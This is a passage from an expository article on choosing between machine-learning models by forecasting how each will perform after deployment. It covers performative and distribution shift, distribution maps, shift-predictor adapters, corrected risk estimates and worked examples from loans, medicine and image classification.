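# Choosing between candidate models by their predicted performance after deployment

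## Why held-out validation can pick the wrong model

Model selection is the stage of a machine-learning project at which a developer chooses among several models trained for the same job. These candidates may differ in architecture, in training data, or only in a few settings. The usual method, called standard validation, is to hold out part of the data before training, score every candidate on that part, and deploy the one that scores best. This method requires few resources and no theory of the application, and it picks well for many problems. But it can pick the wrong model when the data encountered after deployment differ from the held-out data, and collecting more held-out data of the same kind does not fix this.

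### What a held-out score estimates

A held-out score is a model's average loss on the held-out examples, where the loss is a number that grows as the model's prediction gets worse compared with the true answer. Developers use this score to estimate the expected error, which is the mean loss over the whole population the examples come from. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) lists conditions that suffice for this inference: the evaluation data must be independent of the models, the examples must be independent draws from one fixed distribution, and there must be enough of them for the average to come close to the expected error. Under the same conditions, developers can also use held-out scores to compare candidate models on that distribution.

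None of these conditions concerns the future. To conclude that the model with the lower expected error will also do better in use, the developer must assume, usually without saying so, that the data after deployment will follow the same distribution as the data before.

Held-out validation assumes that the data after deployment will resemble the held-out data. That assumption can fail because of an outside shift, which is a change in the data that would happen whichever model the developer deployed. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives population ageing as an example for models used in hospitals. The assumption can also fail because of an induced shift, which is a change that deployment itself causes. The literature calls this a performative shift, and the standard example comes from *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021), the paper that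 founded the study of such shifts in machine learning. A bank estimates each loan applicant's risk of default and charges a higher interest rate where the estimate is high. The higher rate makes the loan harder to repay, so some borrowers default who would have repaid at the ordinary rate. Next year's records then include defaults that the bank's own scores helped to produce.

Applicants may change their behavior in response to a deployed model. ICLR Blogposts' *Performative Prediction made practical* describes a bank engineer whose loan model does very well in testing and performs as expected for the first few weeks after deployment. A few months later, its performance drops because repeat applicants have learned to adjust their finances just enough to get approved.

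Under induced shift, each candidate model leads to its own future data set. A different model would have given different scores, so the bank would have set different rates and different people would have defaulted. Even in principle, no single future data set exists on which to compare the candidates.

### The distribution map and degradation

Perdomo and colleagues express this dependence with a distribution map: a rule D(θ) that gives, for a model with parameters θ, the distribution of the data that arises after its deployment. Let z stand for one data point, usually a set of features together with the true label. The performative risk of a model is its expected loss on the distribution that its own deployment brings about:

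PR(θ) = E[loss(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

The risk on present data has the same form with a different distribution:

R₀(θ) = E[loss(z; θ)], with z drawn from D₀,

where D₀ is the distribution of the data today. If an older model φ is already in service, then D₀ = D(φ), and the held-out set reflects the older model's decisions. Standard validation estimates R₀, while the developer will have to live with PR. Degradation is the difference between the two:

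Δ(θ) = PR(θ) − R₀(θ).

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a review also titled *Performative Prediction*, split the performative risk the same way, into R₀(θ) plus the change on deployment. The identity is trivial, but it shows that a model can achieve low performative risk in two ways. The model can fit present conditions well, which they call learning, or its deployment can shift the data to a distribution on which its loss is smaller, which they call steering.

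Degradation by itself does not make standard validation pick the wrong model. Suppose candidate A has an error of 8% on held-out data and candidate B an error of 9%. If both lose five percentage points in use, they end at 13% and 14%, and A was the right choice although its score was badly off as a forecast. If A loses five points and B only two, they end at 13% and 11%, and the choice was wrong. In general, when A leads on present data, B overtakes it only if

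Δ(A) − Δ(B) > R₀(B) − R₀(A).

Held-out validation picks the wrong model only if the leader's performance drops more after deployment than another candidate's, and the difference between the two drops is larger than the leader's validation lead. Any part of the drop that all candidates share doesn't affect which model is best, however large it is.

A small example from Perdomo and colleagues is simple enough to check by hand. A feature X takes the value +1 or −1 with equal probability. The outcome Y is 1 with probability ½ + μX + εθX and 0 otherwise, where μ measures how far the feature alone predicts the outcome and ε how strongly the prediction pushes the outcome its own way. The model predicts ½ + θX, and the loss is the squared error. Take μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2, and suppose that no informative score is in use yet, so that θ = 0 on present data. The algebra then gives R₀(θ) = ¼ − 0.4θ + θ²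 and PR(θ) = ¼ − 0.4θ + 0.6θ². For three candidates:

| Candidate θ | Risk on present data | Risk after deployment | Degradation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.210 | 0.194 | −0.016 |
| 0.25 | 0.213 | 0.188 | −0.025 |
| 0.33 | 0.227 | 0.183 | −0.044 |

Standard validation ranks them from top to bottom, and deployment turns the order upside down. All three improve in use, since the predictions are partly self-fulfilling, but the boldest candidate improves most. (Whether a lender ought to want this kind of improvement is another matter: the loss falls because the outcomes have become easier to predict, and some of those outcomes are defaults.)

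Outside shift can reverse a ranking too. It presents every candidate with the same new data, but the candidates need not suffer equally. If inflation changes what a given income means, a credit model that leans heavily on stated income will lose more than one that leans on repayment history. In practice the two sources usually come mixed, and Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, write the data distribution at time t as

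Dₜ(θ) = (1 − αₜ) D(θ) + αₜ Pₜ,

where Pₜ is a distribution that drifts for its own reasons and αₜ, between 0 and 1, is its share. At αₜ = 0 all of the shift is induced. At αₜ = 1 the model has no influence on the data at all.

The evidence on how often rankings reverse is mixed. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports that model rankings replicate surprisingly well even where absolute scores do not. But *Benchmarking the Domain Gap* (2026), which compared models that read video from swallowed capsule cameras, found a ranking that carried over well to one new data set and poorly to another.

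### Three kinds of shift

Forecasting how a model will degrade requires some account of what will change. The joint distribution of features X and labels Y factors in two ways, P(X, Y) = P(Y|X)P(X) = P(X|Y)P(Y). *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of software that tracks what students know, classifies distribution shifts by which of these factors changes. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) applies the same classification to large general-purpose models.

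Under covariate shift, P(X) changes but P(Y|X) stays the same. Fybish and Susnjak give the example of a triage system that changes which patients come to a hospital and when, but not which illness a given set of symptoms indicates.

Under label shift, the class frequencies P(Y) change, but examples within each class look the same as before, so P(X|Y) stays fixed. During an influenza season, for example, more patients have influenza, but their symptoms are the usual ones. A model can also cause label shift. If a mail filter catches most advertising but misses most phishing, senders of unwanted mail have a reason to switch to phishing.

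Concept shift is a change in P(Y|X), the relationship the model has learned. When a hospital gives follow-up care to patients with a high predicted risk of readmission and the care works, patients with the same records as before now stay out of hospital. The bank's higher interest rate also changes the outcome, but it makes default more likely. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) isolates this case by holding P(X) fixed and letting the deployed model change only the outcome.

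Real deployments do not always fall into one class, and a small difference in behaviour can decide which class applies. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, consider two ways loan applicants might respond to a model. If applicants actually improve their finances, P(X) changes but P(Y|X) does not. Both change if applicants only make their figures look better, because the same figures now belong to riskier people.

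### Why retraining is not a forecast

The common response to any of these shifts is to deploy a model, collect the data that follow, retrain on them, and repeat. Perdomo and colleagues call the idealised version repeated risk minimisation. Each round uses data that arose under the previous model, so retraining corrects for a shift only after it has happened, and the deployer bears the loss in the meantime. In *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) note that a bank may wait several years to observe the new default rate. Its data may also be unrepresentative, since it observes repayment only from applicants it accepted. Valdrighi and colleagues prove that retraining on those applicants alone can produce parameters as far from the full-data solution as the allowed range permits, even when the model has no effect on the population.

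If the data are complete and retraining converges, however, it arrives at a performatively stable model, which has the lowest risk of all models on the data that its own deployment produces. In the example above, retraining from θ = 0 gives 0.2, then 0.24, then 0.248, and converges to μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25. But the model with the lowest performative risk is μ/(1 − 2ε) ≈ 0.33. Retraining never reaches it because each round treats the current data as fixed and doesn't account for how the next model will change them.

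The difference between the stable and optimal models is slight here, but the stable model can also be the worst one available. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives an example where the data are a single value z = εθ and the loss is −βθz + (γ/2)θ². Fitting a new model to the data produced by the old one multiplies the parameter by εβ/γ. With β = γ = 1 and ε = 0.75, the parameter shrinks by a quarter each round and tends to zero, the only stable point. But substituting z = εθ into the loss gives the loss after deployment, PR(θ) = −0.25θ², which is highest at zero, so each round of retraining brings the model closer to the worst one. Perdomo and colleagues had shown that stable and optimal models are close together when the loss is sufficiently curved and responds only mildly to changes in the data. Miller and colleagues argue that in many settings the resulting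 bound is too loose to rule anything out. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that it is still an open question which realistic conditions make the two coincide.

Stability is appealing partly because a deployer can check it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that the deployer can collect data under the current model and look for another model with lower risk on those data. If there is none, the deployer can declare the current model stable. Optimality has no such check, because someone choosing between candidates needs to know how each would perform after its own deployment, and data collected under one model generally don't show this for another.

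### Choosing by forecast

The alternative is to estimate each candidate's degradation before deploying any of them. *Adjusting Pretrained Backbones for Performativity* (Demirel, Kong and colleagues, 2024) proposes this for deep networks. The first step is to describe whether the shift comes from outside or from the model, which part of the distribution moves, and what property of a model determines how far it moves. Most of the assumptions are made in this step. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no data set that records a real distribution map, so the description has to come from earlier deployments, simulation or knowledge of the domain.

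The developer uses the description to forecast how each candidate would perform on the data it would meet after deployment. A candidate's anticipated degradation is the drop from its held-out score to its forecast score, and a candidate with a large drop is brittle. Forecast errors affect the choice only insofar as they differ between candidates. If every forecast is three points too low, the developer still selects the right candidate, but a one-point error on a single candidate can lead to the wrong choice when the candidates are close. The developer then deploys the candidate with the best forecast and, once new data arrive, compares its anticipated degradation with its realised degradation, the drop that actually occurred. No one can check the forecasts for the rejected candidates this way, because those candidates are never deployed.

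## Learning how a model changes the data it will meet

To forecast how a candidate will perform on data that its own deployment changes, a developer must estimate the distribution map D(θ). Estimating it as a function of the parameters θ is infeasible, because even a small image classifier such as ResNet18 has more than eleven million parameters, and each deployment reveals the map at only one setting of them. Kehrenberg and colleagues add that a map defined over parameters works for only one architecture, because the same parameter values have a different meaning in a different network.

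Some methods don't require learning the map from a model to the data it will meet. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) builds on a proof by Farina and Perdomo that, for any such map, a deployer can find an approximately stable mixture of models in a number of deployments that grows only polynomially as the tolerance shrinks. But finding a stable mixture does not give the deployer a forecast of each candidate's performance.

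### Choosing a shift statistic

The problem becomes manageable because people seldom react to parameters. Kehrenberg and colleagues quote a remark by Izzo and co-authors that only a population of data scientists would do so. Everyone else reacts to what the model does, and a few numbers may describe that well enough. These numbers are the shift statistic, S. Demirel and colleagues write the assumption as

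Sₜ = Stat(fₜ, Pₜ) and Pₜ₊₁(X, Y) = P(X, Y | S = Sₜ),

where fₜ is the model deployed in round t and Pₜ is the data distribution in that round. The statistic is sufficient if the second equation holds: given Sₜ, nothing else about the model or the past helps to predict the next round's data. Two models with the same statistic must then lead to the same data, however different they are inside. The rule that turns S into data must also stay the same from round to round.

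Which statistic is sufficient depends on who reacts and to what. A dynamic benchmark is a test set whose makers keep adding examples of the kind that current models get wrong. The next data then depend on where the model fails, so accuracy on each class is a natural choice. If users leave a service that works badly for people like them, accuracy on each subgroup fits better. If the deployer acts on individual predictions, as a bank does when it sets interest rates, the statistic has to contain predictions, for instance those the model makes on past data.

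The developer must decide whose predictions affect each person's outcome. Kehrenberg and colleagues give the example of school districts that offer extra help to students with a low predicted chance of graduating. If a district has ample funds, a student's outcome depends only on that student's own prediction. But if the budget is fixed, helping one student leaves less for others, so each outcome depends on the predictions for the whole school.

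Demirel and colleagues assume that experts can name the statistic, and leave learning it from data to future work. For a mail filter, the catch rate for each kind of unwanted mail is sufficient if senders notice only how much of each kind gets through. If they also test which wordings get through, two filters with equal catch rates can attract different mail. Records from earlier filters may not show this if those filters all had the same weakness.

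What S must include also depends on how quickly the population responds to a model. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe populations in which only some people respond in each round, so the new distribution is a mixture of the previous one and D(θ). The next class shares then depend on both the current shares and the model, and S must include both. A longer statistic is less likely to omit something the next distribution depends on, but it is harder to learn from, because each deployment supplies only one example of a statistic and the data that followed it.

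### The adapter

Demirel and colleagues restrict the problem to label shift. The only unknown is then Λ, the list of class shares in the next round. Their method leaves a pretrained network, the backbone, unchanged and adds a small network T, the shift predictor, which takes the statistic and returns a forecast of Λ. It works as follows:

1. Deploy the backbone and record its accuracy on each class, S₀.
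2. In the next round, collect labelled data and count the class shares, Λ₁.
3. Store the pair (S₀, Λ₁) in a memory.
4. Train T on all the pairs in the memory, so that it predicts the shares from the statistic.
5. Use T's forecast to correct the backbone's outputs.
6. Record the class accuracies of the corrected model, deploy it, and go back to step 2.

In the experiments, T has 117,348 trainable parameters, about a hundredth as many as ResNet18. Training it takes negligible compute compared with retraining the backbone.

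The correction in step 5 multiplies the backbone's score for each class i by the ratio of the predicted share to the share in the backbone's training data:

λᵢ = T(S)ᵢ / Λᵢᵖʳᵉ.

The corrected model then picks the class with the largest product. Suppose that a filter gives a message a probability of 0.6 of being advertising and 0.4 of being phishing, and that the two were equally common in training. If T forecasts 30% advertising and 70% phishing, the ratios are 0.6 and 1.4 and the products 0.36 and 0.56, so the filter now labels the message as phishing. (The scores here are probabilities. On logits, the raw scores from which a network computes its probabilities, the same correction adds the logarithm of λᵢ.)

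Bayes' rule shows why this is optimal under pure label shift. The probability of class i given features x is P(x|i)P(i)/P(x). Label shift changes P(i) but not P(x|i), so the new probability is the old one multiplied by the ratio of the class's new share to its old share, and by P_old(x)/P_new(x). This last factor is the same for every class, so it doesn't affect which class is most probable, and choosing the most probable class minimises the expected error. The argument requires accurate probabilities from the backbone and accurate shares from T. Demirel and colleagues formally state that P(Y|X) is unaffected, but their proof uses a fixed P(X|Y). If P(Y|X) stayed fixed, the backbone would need no correction.

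The reweighting is an established technique. *Label Shift Aware Adaptation for Online Zero-shot Learning with Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training* (2026) applies it to CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and estimates the class shares as new data arrive. The adapter adds a forecast of these shares, made before deployment, which is needed to choose between candidates.

However, the forecast is circular. The correction raises accuracy on some classes and lowers it on others, so the corrected model's statistic differs from the one given to T. During retraining, Demirel and colleagues give T the statistic of the previous round's model, which is a good approximation once the models change little between rounds, but a worse one in early rounds.

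Step 2 also assumes that the developer sees everyone's label, but a lender sees labels only for the applicants it accepts. Suppose it accepts 70% of applicants, 5% of these default, and somewhere between 10% and 40% of the rejected applicants would have defaulted. The share of defaulters among all applicants is then anywhere from 6.5% to 15.5%, so there is no single value to train T on. Valdrighi and colleagues train against the worst case within the interval. Their bound on the distance between their update and the one that full labels would give grows with the fraction rejected times the width of the interval for the rejected applicants' default rate, here 0.3 × 0.3, or nine percentage points.

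T's forecast also has no margin of error. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) addresses this problem for retraining in general, including language models whose updates change the data they will train on next. Uncertainty carries over from one round of retraining to the next, and a valid confidence region requires estimating from data how strongly the data distribution responds to the model.

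### Tests on simulated shifts

Demirel and colleagues tested the adapter on real data with simulated shifts. They used five data sets: the image collections CIFAR-100 and ImageNet100, with 100 classes each; TerraIncognita, which holds photographs of wild animals in ten classes; and two text collections, Amazon reviews and AGNews. After each round, the simulation sets class i's share of the next round in proportion to exp(Sᵢ/τ), where Sᵢ is the model's accuracy on that class. The researchers did not give T this formula. A negative τ makes well-classified classes rarer, as a dynamic benchmark would. If the model's accuracy is 90% on one class and 60% on another, the first class makes up 27% of the next round at τ = −0.3 and 5% at τ = −0.1. For each data set, the researchers chose three values of τ to produce initial accuracy drops of about 2, 5 and 10 percentage points, and ran 200 rounds at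 each value.

T typically adapted to the shift within the first ten rounds. The table shows the average accuracy gain over an unadjusted backbone under the strongest shift, alongside the gain of an oracle that applies the same correction using the true class shares.

| Data set | Gain with T's forecast (points) | Gain with true shares (points) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 3.31 | 9.4 |
| ImageNet100 | 4.25 | 6.88 |

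The adapter obtained about a third of the possible gain on CIFAR-100 and three fifths on ImageNet100. On the text collections, it gained 2.83 points (Amazon) and 1.3 points (AGNews). Noise in the records is a likelier cause of the gap to the oracle than slow learning at the start, since the first ten rounds are only a twentieth of the run. The simulation draws roughly a thousand labelled training examples per round, so with 100 classes a typical class's share is estimated from about ten. The TerraIncognita results fit this explanation. With only ten classes, T predicted the shares very accurately after a few rounds, and the adapter almost matched the oracle. However, the gap to the oracle reflects more than T's error, because each method received data shaped by its own models.

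Ordinary retraining did worse than leaving the backbone alone under the strongest shift, although it used every label from the current round. It made the model favour the classes that were common in that round, and once the model was good at them, the simulated rule made them rare. But under the two weaker shifts on TerraIncognita, retraining overtook even the oracle, because it kept improving the backbone, while the correction only adjusts for class shares.

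In a harder test, the researchers also changed the locations where the TerraIncognita photographs were taken, so the images themselves shifted. Accuracy averaged 78.25% with the adapter and 75.39% without it. Both figures have standard errors above three points, so this is weak evidence that the method still helps under a second kind of shift.

The most useful result for model selection is that the shift predictor T still improved accuracy after the backbone changed. Demirel and colleagues trained T with ResNet18 on ImageNet100 and then froze T. Over another 200 rounds, they replaced ResNet18 with the larger ResNet34 at round 60, and ResNet34 with ResNet50 at round 120. Accuracy with the frozen T stayed above that of the unadjusted backbones throughout. T works with different backbones because its input is a list of class accuracies, which any model for the same classes has. One shift predictor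 can therefore serve several candidates without a trial deployment of each. The researchers also used T to rank candidates.

Two things limit how far this result generalizes. First, the three ResNets belong to one family and may have similar strengths. A candidate with very different class accuracies would force T to extrapolate, and a record of successive retrained models may contain nothing similar. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a protocol by Lin and Zrnic that deploys deliberately varied models first, which gives better coverage but exposes users to models that the developer would not otherwise have released. Second, the simulation computes the shift from class accuracy, so class accuracy is sufficient to predict the shift by construction. The tests show that a small network can learn such a rule from few deployments, but not whether real users or benchmark makers follow one.

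### Correcting the held-out score when the form of the effect is known

A developer who already knows how predictions change outcomes needs no record of past deployments. Kirev, Baltadzhiev and Konstantinov (2025), in *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity*, study classifiers h that output 1 or −1 and assume a linear effect. Let p(x) be the probability that Y = 1 for a person with features x before deployment. Afterwards it becomes

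a₁p(x) + a₂ if h(x) = 1, and a₃p(x) + a₄ if h(x) = −1.

One of their examples is a medical prognosis that affects the patient. Y = 1 means that the disease progresses. Suppose a pessimistic forecast causes stress that makes progression more likely, while an optimistic one has no effect. Then a₁ = 1 − a, a₂ = a, a₃ = 1 and a₄ = 0, where a is the strength of the effect.

The error after deployment has two parts: cases with h = 1 in which Y turns out to be −1, and cases with h = −1 in which Y turns out to be 1. Substituting the new probabilities gives

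PR(h) = (1 − a₂)P[h = 1] − a₁P[Y = 1, h = 1] + a₃P[Y = 1, h = −1] + a₄P[h = −1].

All four probabilities on the right refer to the data before deployment, so the developer can estimate them by counting cases in the held-out set. The result, the corrected empirical risk, is an unbiased estimate of the performative risk for any fixed candidate.

Suppose a = 0.2 and 400 of 1,000 held-out patients get worse. Candidate A raises 100 false alarms and misses 100 cases, while candidate B raises 20 false alarms and misses 175 cases.

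| Candidate | Held-out error | Corrected error |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20.0% | 18.0% |
| B | 19.5% | 19.1% |

Standard validation picks B, but the corrected score picks A because a fifth of the false alarms come true and A raises more of them. Someone who cares about the patients may object to that reason, but the corrected score is right as a forecast of error. In this example A has the lower predicted error for any a above 0.0625, so the developer doesn't need to know the effect precisely.

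In general the constants matter more. Kirev and colleagues consider a developer who knows each of the four constants only to within an interval, where the lengths of the intervals sum to ε. With plentiful data, a developer who takes the midpoints as guesses and chooses by the corrected risk comes within ε of the best performative risk. More held-out data can't remove this error. Every learning method loses at least ε/4 in some cases, with probability at least one half. The constants have to come from elsewhere, such as an earlier deployment or a randomised experiment.

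The method also fails if the effect doesn't have the form the formula assumes, in which each outcome depends only on the prediction for that case. Kirev and colleagues use traffic as another example, where a road that an app labels as quiet attracts drivers and becomes busier. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that travel times depend on what the app recommends to all the other drivers. A quiet road will gain more traffic if it is the only one on the map, and the formula's four constants cannot represent that.

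A more general version also allows the features to shift. It weights each held-out example by how much more or less common such examples will be after deployment. The developer must know these weights, and the weights must have an upper limit. The method can't account for kinds of cases that the held-out set could never contain, because it has no examples of them to weight.

Kirev and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data, credit records and US census data, with simulated effects. Training on the corrected risk outperformed ordinary training, and the gap widened as the effect grew stronger. When they simulated repeated retraining on the credit records, it reached the same classifier as their method with one set of constants, but kept switching between two classifiers with another. In the main comparisons, the learner received the same constants that generated the shift, so these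 comparisons test the method under its own assumptions and don't measure how often real effects are linear.

### Modelling how people respond

When the developer knows why people react but not how many will, a model of their choices can supply the missing structure. Bracale, Maity and colleagues (2024), in *Learning the Distribution Map in Reverse Causal Performative Prediction*, assume that a model affects the data only through actions that people take, such as training for a job. Writing A for the action,

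D_θ(X, Y, A) = D_θ(A) × D(X, Y | A).

The deployed model changes how many people take each action, but among those who take the same action, the data look the same under every model.

Their running example is a labour-market model by Coate and Loury. An employer hires everyone whose test score exceeds a threshold θ. A worker can pay a personal cost to acquire a skill, and does so if the cost is less than the expected gain in wages,

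I(θ) = wage × (chance that a skilled worker passes − chance that an unskilled worker passes).

The share of skilled workers is then the share whose cost is below I(θ). With the wage set to 1, I = 0.2 both for a lenient threshold that passes 95% of skilled and 75% of unskilled workers and for a strict one that passes 25% and 5%. In theory, both thresholds lead to the same share of skilled workers, because under either one the skill raises a worker's chance of passing by only 20 percentage points. I(θ) is thus a one-number shift statistic derived from economic reasoning about the workers. Because the action here is also the label, the shift is a label shift, and the fitted response curve serves as T.

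The employer fits the curve to the shares of skilled workers observed under several past thresholds. Bracale and colleagues use monotone regression, which finds the best-fitting curve that never falls as the incentive rises. The method gives more weight to shares from larger samples. If 30% of workers were skilled at I = 0.2 and 60% at I = 0.5, a new threshold with I = 0.35 should produce a share between 30% and 60%. At I = 0.7, the monotone shape implies only that the share will be at least 60%. Past thresholds therefore have to span the incentives that the candidates would create. If the employer can choose which thresholds to try, the researchers recommend more trials where the observed shares are noisier.

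The employer can estimate the share of skilled workers without observing skill directly. If 90% of skilled and 20% of unskilled workers pass some other test, and 55% of all workers pass it, then half of them are skilled, since (0.55 − 0.20)/(0.90 − 0.20) = 0.5. The assumed benefit doesn't have to be exact either. If the employer assumes a wage twice the true one, the fitted costs also double and the predicted shares stay the same. More generally, the fitted costs compensate for an error in the benefit as long as the share taking each action still rises with that action's assumed advantage over the others.

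The approach fails when the data within an action change. If unskilled workers learn to pass the test through coaching, their pass rate rises, and both the estimated incentive and the estimated share of skilled workers are wrong. The employer could add coaching as a separate action, but would then have to learn the distribution of coached workers' data and fit a response with more dimensions. In the extreme case, where the action is the complete record (X, Y), the assumption holds trivially, but the developer is back to learning the whole distribution map. Bracale and colleagues tested their method only in simulations, where people behaved as the model assumes.

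A short list of actions suits the decision to acquire a skill better than it suits applicants' gradual adjustments to their income or debts. *Microfoundation Inference for Strategic Prediction* (Bracale, Somerstep and colleagues, 2024) covers this continuous case. It assumes that each person moves from features z to the features z′ that maximise the benefit under the model minus the cost of moving. The method takes the benefit as known and finds the cost function that best aligns the data from before and after deployment, without tracking individuals. If no data from before deployment survive, it can instead use data collected after several different models were deployed.

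A handful of deployments can't determine an arbitrary cost function, because they show only where people moved under those particular models. The researchers therefore restrict the search to Bregman divergences, a family of costs that includes the squared distance many earlier papers assumed. Estimating the cost is worthwhile because, in their regression example, a developer who assumes the wrong one can end up with a model that does worse than predicting zero for everyone.

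## Forecasting each candidate's accuracy and ranking the candidates

The shift predictor T forecasts class shares for each candidate model. To choose between the candidates, the developer has to convert those shares into a forecast of each candidate's accuracy.

### From class shares to accuracy

Let Sᵢ be the candidate's accuracy on held-out examples of class i, and T(S)ᵢ the share of class i that T forecasts if this candidate goes into service. Then

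forecast accuracy = Σᵢ T(S)ᵢ × Sᵢ.

The developer runs each candidate once over the held-out data, records its accuracy on each class, passes these accuracies to T, and adds up the products. The candidate with the largest sum is forecast to perform best.

The formula assumes that a model's accuracy on each class stays the same after deployment. This holds under label shift, because the distribution of examples within each class doesn't change, so a fixed model gets the same fraction of them right. Label shift is a natural assumption when the class causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) gives weather forecasting as a case where the assumption makes no sense. Today's atmospheric conditions cause tomorrow's rain, so a wetter season means that the conditions have changed too, and a model's accuracy on rainy days may change with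 them.

The ordinary held-out score is the same sum with the present class shares Λ⁰ in place of the forecast ones. Subtracting one from the other gives the anticipated degradation:

anticipated degradation = Σᵢ (Λ⁰ᵢ − T(S)ᵢ) × Sᵢ.

A candidate loses accuracy to the extent that the data move from classes it handles well to classes it handles badly. If it is equally accurate on every class, it loses nothing, whatever T forecasts. With two classes, the expression shrinks to a product that Volpi, Moreo and Sebastiani (2025), in *Transductive Model Selection under Prior Probability Shift*, derive for label shift in general:

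(p − q) × (accuracy on class 1 − accuracy on class 2),

where p is the share of class 1 today and q its share later. They use it to show that the held-out score is a biased estimate of later accuracy however many held-out examples the developer has. The bias disappears only if the class shares stay put or the two accuracies happen to be equal.

The same method works for measures other than accuracy. If some mistakes are worse than others, the developer can replace Sᵢ with the candidate's average loss on class i, and the sum then forecasts its performative risk. A measure such as precision (the fraction of cases labelled as class 1 that belong to it) is not an average over classes, so to forecast it the developer needs the full table of how often the candidate assigns each label to cases of each class. Multiplying each class's row by that class's forecast share gives the table expected after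 deployment.

Using the same held-out examples to compute both the input to T and the accuracies in the sum introduces a small bias. Suppose the data are expected to move towards classes the model gets wrong, and the held-out examples of one class happen to be unusually hard. The measured accuracy on that class is then too low, and T forecasts a larger share for it. The sum therefore gives extra weight to an accuracy that is too low, which makes the forecast too pessimistic. If the data are expected to move towards classes the model gets right, the forecast is too optimistic for the same reason. A developer with enough data can instead compute the input to T on one half of the held-out set and the accuracies on the other.

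If the developer intends to deploy the winner with the adapter's correction, the forecast becomes circular, as it does for the adapter itself. The developer can alternate between forecasting the shares and recomputing the corrected model's class accuracies until the numbers stop changing, although they are not guaranteed to. The examples and tests on induced shift below rank the candidates without a correction.

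### An example with two classes

Suppose two classes are equally common today. Model A classifies 98% of class 1 and 70% of class 2 correctly, an average of 84%. Model B classifies 84% of class 1 and 82% of class 2 correctly, an average of 83%, so A ranks higher in standard validation.

Now let the next round's shares be proportional to exp(accuracy/τ), the rule that Demirel and colleagues use in their simulations. At τ = −0.2, model A's two classes get weights exp(−4.9) and exp(−3.5). Class 2 therefore becomes about four times as common as class 1, with shares of 80% and 20%, and A's accuracy falls to

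0.198 × 98% + 0.802 × 70% ≈ 75.5%.

Model B's accuracies are so close together that the shares under B barely change, and its overall accuracy stays near 83.0%. With τ = +0.2, the shares under A swap values, and A's overall accuracy rises to about 92.5%. The table also includes two weaker responses.

| Response τ | Share of class 2 if A is deployed | Accuracy of A | Accuracy of B |
|---|---|---|---|
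| none | 50% | 84.0% | 83.0% |
| −5 | 51% | 83.6% | 83.0% |
| −1 | 57% | 82.1% | 83.0% |
| −0.2 | 80% | 75.5% | 83.0% |
| +0.2 | 20% | 92.5% | 83.0% |

The sign of τ depends on who reacts to the model. It is negative for a dynamic benchmark and positive if, for example, users of a photo app submit more of the pictures it recognises well because it is useful for those. The same two models could face either population. A developer who knows that people will react but gets the direction wrong would choose A over B with more confidence than standard validation gives, and would end up 7.5 points worse off.

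How strong the reaction is matters less once its direction is clear. B overtakes A as soon as class 2 makes up more than about 54% of the data that A meets, which happens for any τ between roughly −1.95 and zero. For weak responses that start from equal shares there is a convenient approximation:

forecast accuracy ≈ mean class accuracy + (variance of the class accuracies)/τ.

The variance is 0.0196 for A and 0.0001 for B. A negative τ in effect subtracts a penalty for uneven accuracy across classes from the usual score, and a positive τ adds a bonus for it. As the response gets very strong, the forecast approaches the model's accuracy on its worst class if τ is negative, or on its best class if τ is positive. Standard validation is the special case in which nobody responds.

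Overall accuracy can also hide changes in how reliable each predicted label is. Today, 77% of the items A assigns to class 1 belong there. At τ = −0.2 only 45% do, because most of the data then comes from class 2, and A assigns 30% of class 2 items to class 1.

### The selection test on CIFAR-100

Demirel and colleagues tested this way of choosing on three CIFAR-100 image classifiers that differ only in the random weights from which training started. Because the researchers simulated the shift, they could let each candidate cause its own shift and measure every outcome, which developers can't do in a real deployment.

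| Model | Held-out accuracy | Forecast accuracy | Accuracy after deployment | Predicted drop | Realised drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.60 | 76.42 | 72.50 | 6.18 | 10.10 |
| 2 | 82.12 | 77.66 | 78.72 | 4.46 | 3.40 |
| 3 | 81.80 | 77.53 | 75.90 | 4.27 | 5.90 |

The forecast picks model 2, which ends up the most accurate, and ranks the other two correctly. Standard validation picks model 1, which ends last, 6.22 percentage points below model 2, even though the candidates looked interchangeable before deployment. Near-identical models probably fare so differently because, under a strong adverse response, the next round consists largely of the few classes on which a model is worst, and those classes can vary between training runs.

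The forecast predicts accuracy much better than the held-out score does, but it is still rough. Its average error is 2.2 points, compared with 6.5 when the held-out score is used as the forecast. The largest error is on model 1, whose accuracy falls almost four points further than predicted. The forecasts are also too close together, spanning 1.24 points from best to worst, while the outcomes span 6.22. T seems to have learned which direction each model's accuracy would move but to have underestimated how far apart the models would end up.

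The order of models 2 and 3 deserves little weight. Their forecasts differ by only 0.13 points, and a slightly different T could easily have reversed them. Their outcomes differ by 2.82 points, but that gap is uncertain because the simulation tests on only 2,000 images per round. If each outcome comes from one such round, its standard error is nearly one point, and the standard error of the difference between two models is about 1.3. The gap between models 2 and 3 is then about two standard errors, and the gap between models 1 and 2 is more than four. The test does show, with some confidence, that the forecast correctly marked model 1 as a poor choice.

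A warning like that could also be luck. Three models can be ranked in six orders, so a random forecast would match the true order one time in six and identify the worst model one time in three.

Standard validation picked the worst of the three candidates, but the table does not show that it does systematic harm. The three held-out scores lie within 0.8 points of one another, too close to give much of a ranking on a sample of this size. The choice was therefore close to random, and a random choice would have given 75.7% on average. A forecast is most useful when, as here, the present data give almost no reason to prefer one candidate but their performance will diverge in use.

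### Eight candidates instead of three

Demirel and colleagues give a longer version of the test in their appendix, which covers eight models and is better evidence. Eight models form 28 pairs, and one can count the pairs in which a criterion ranks the better model first.

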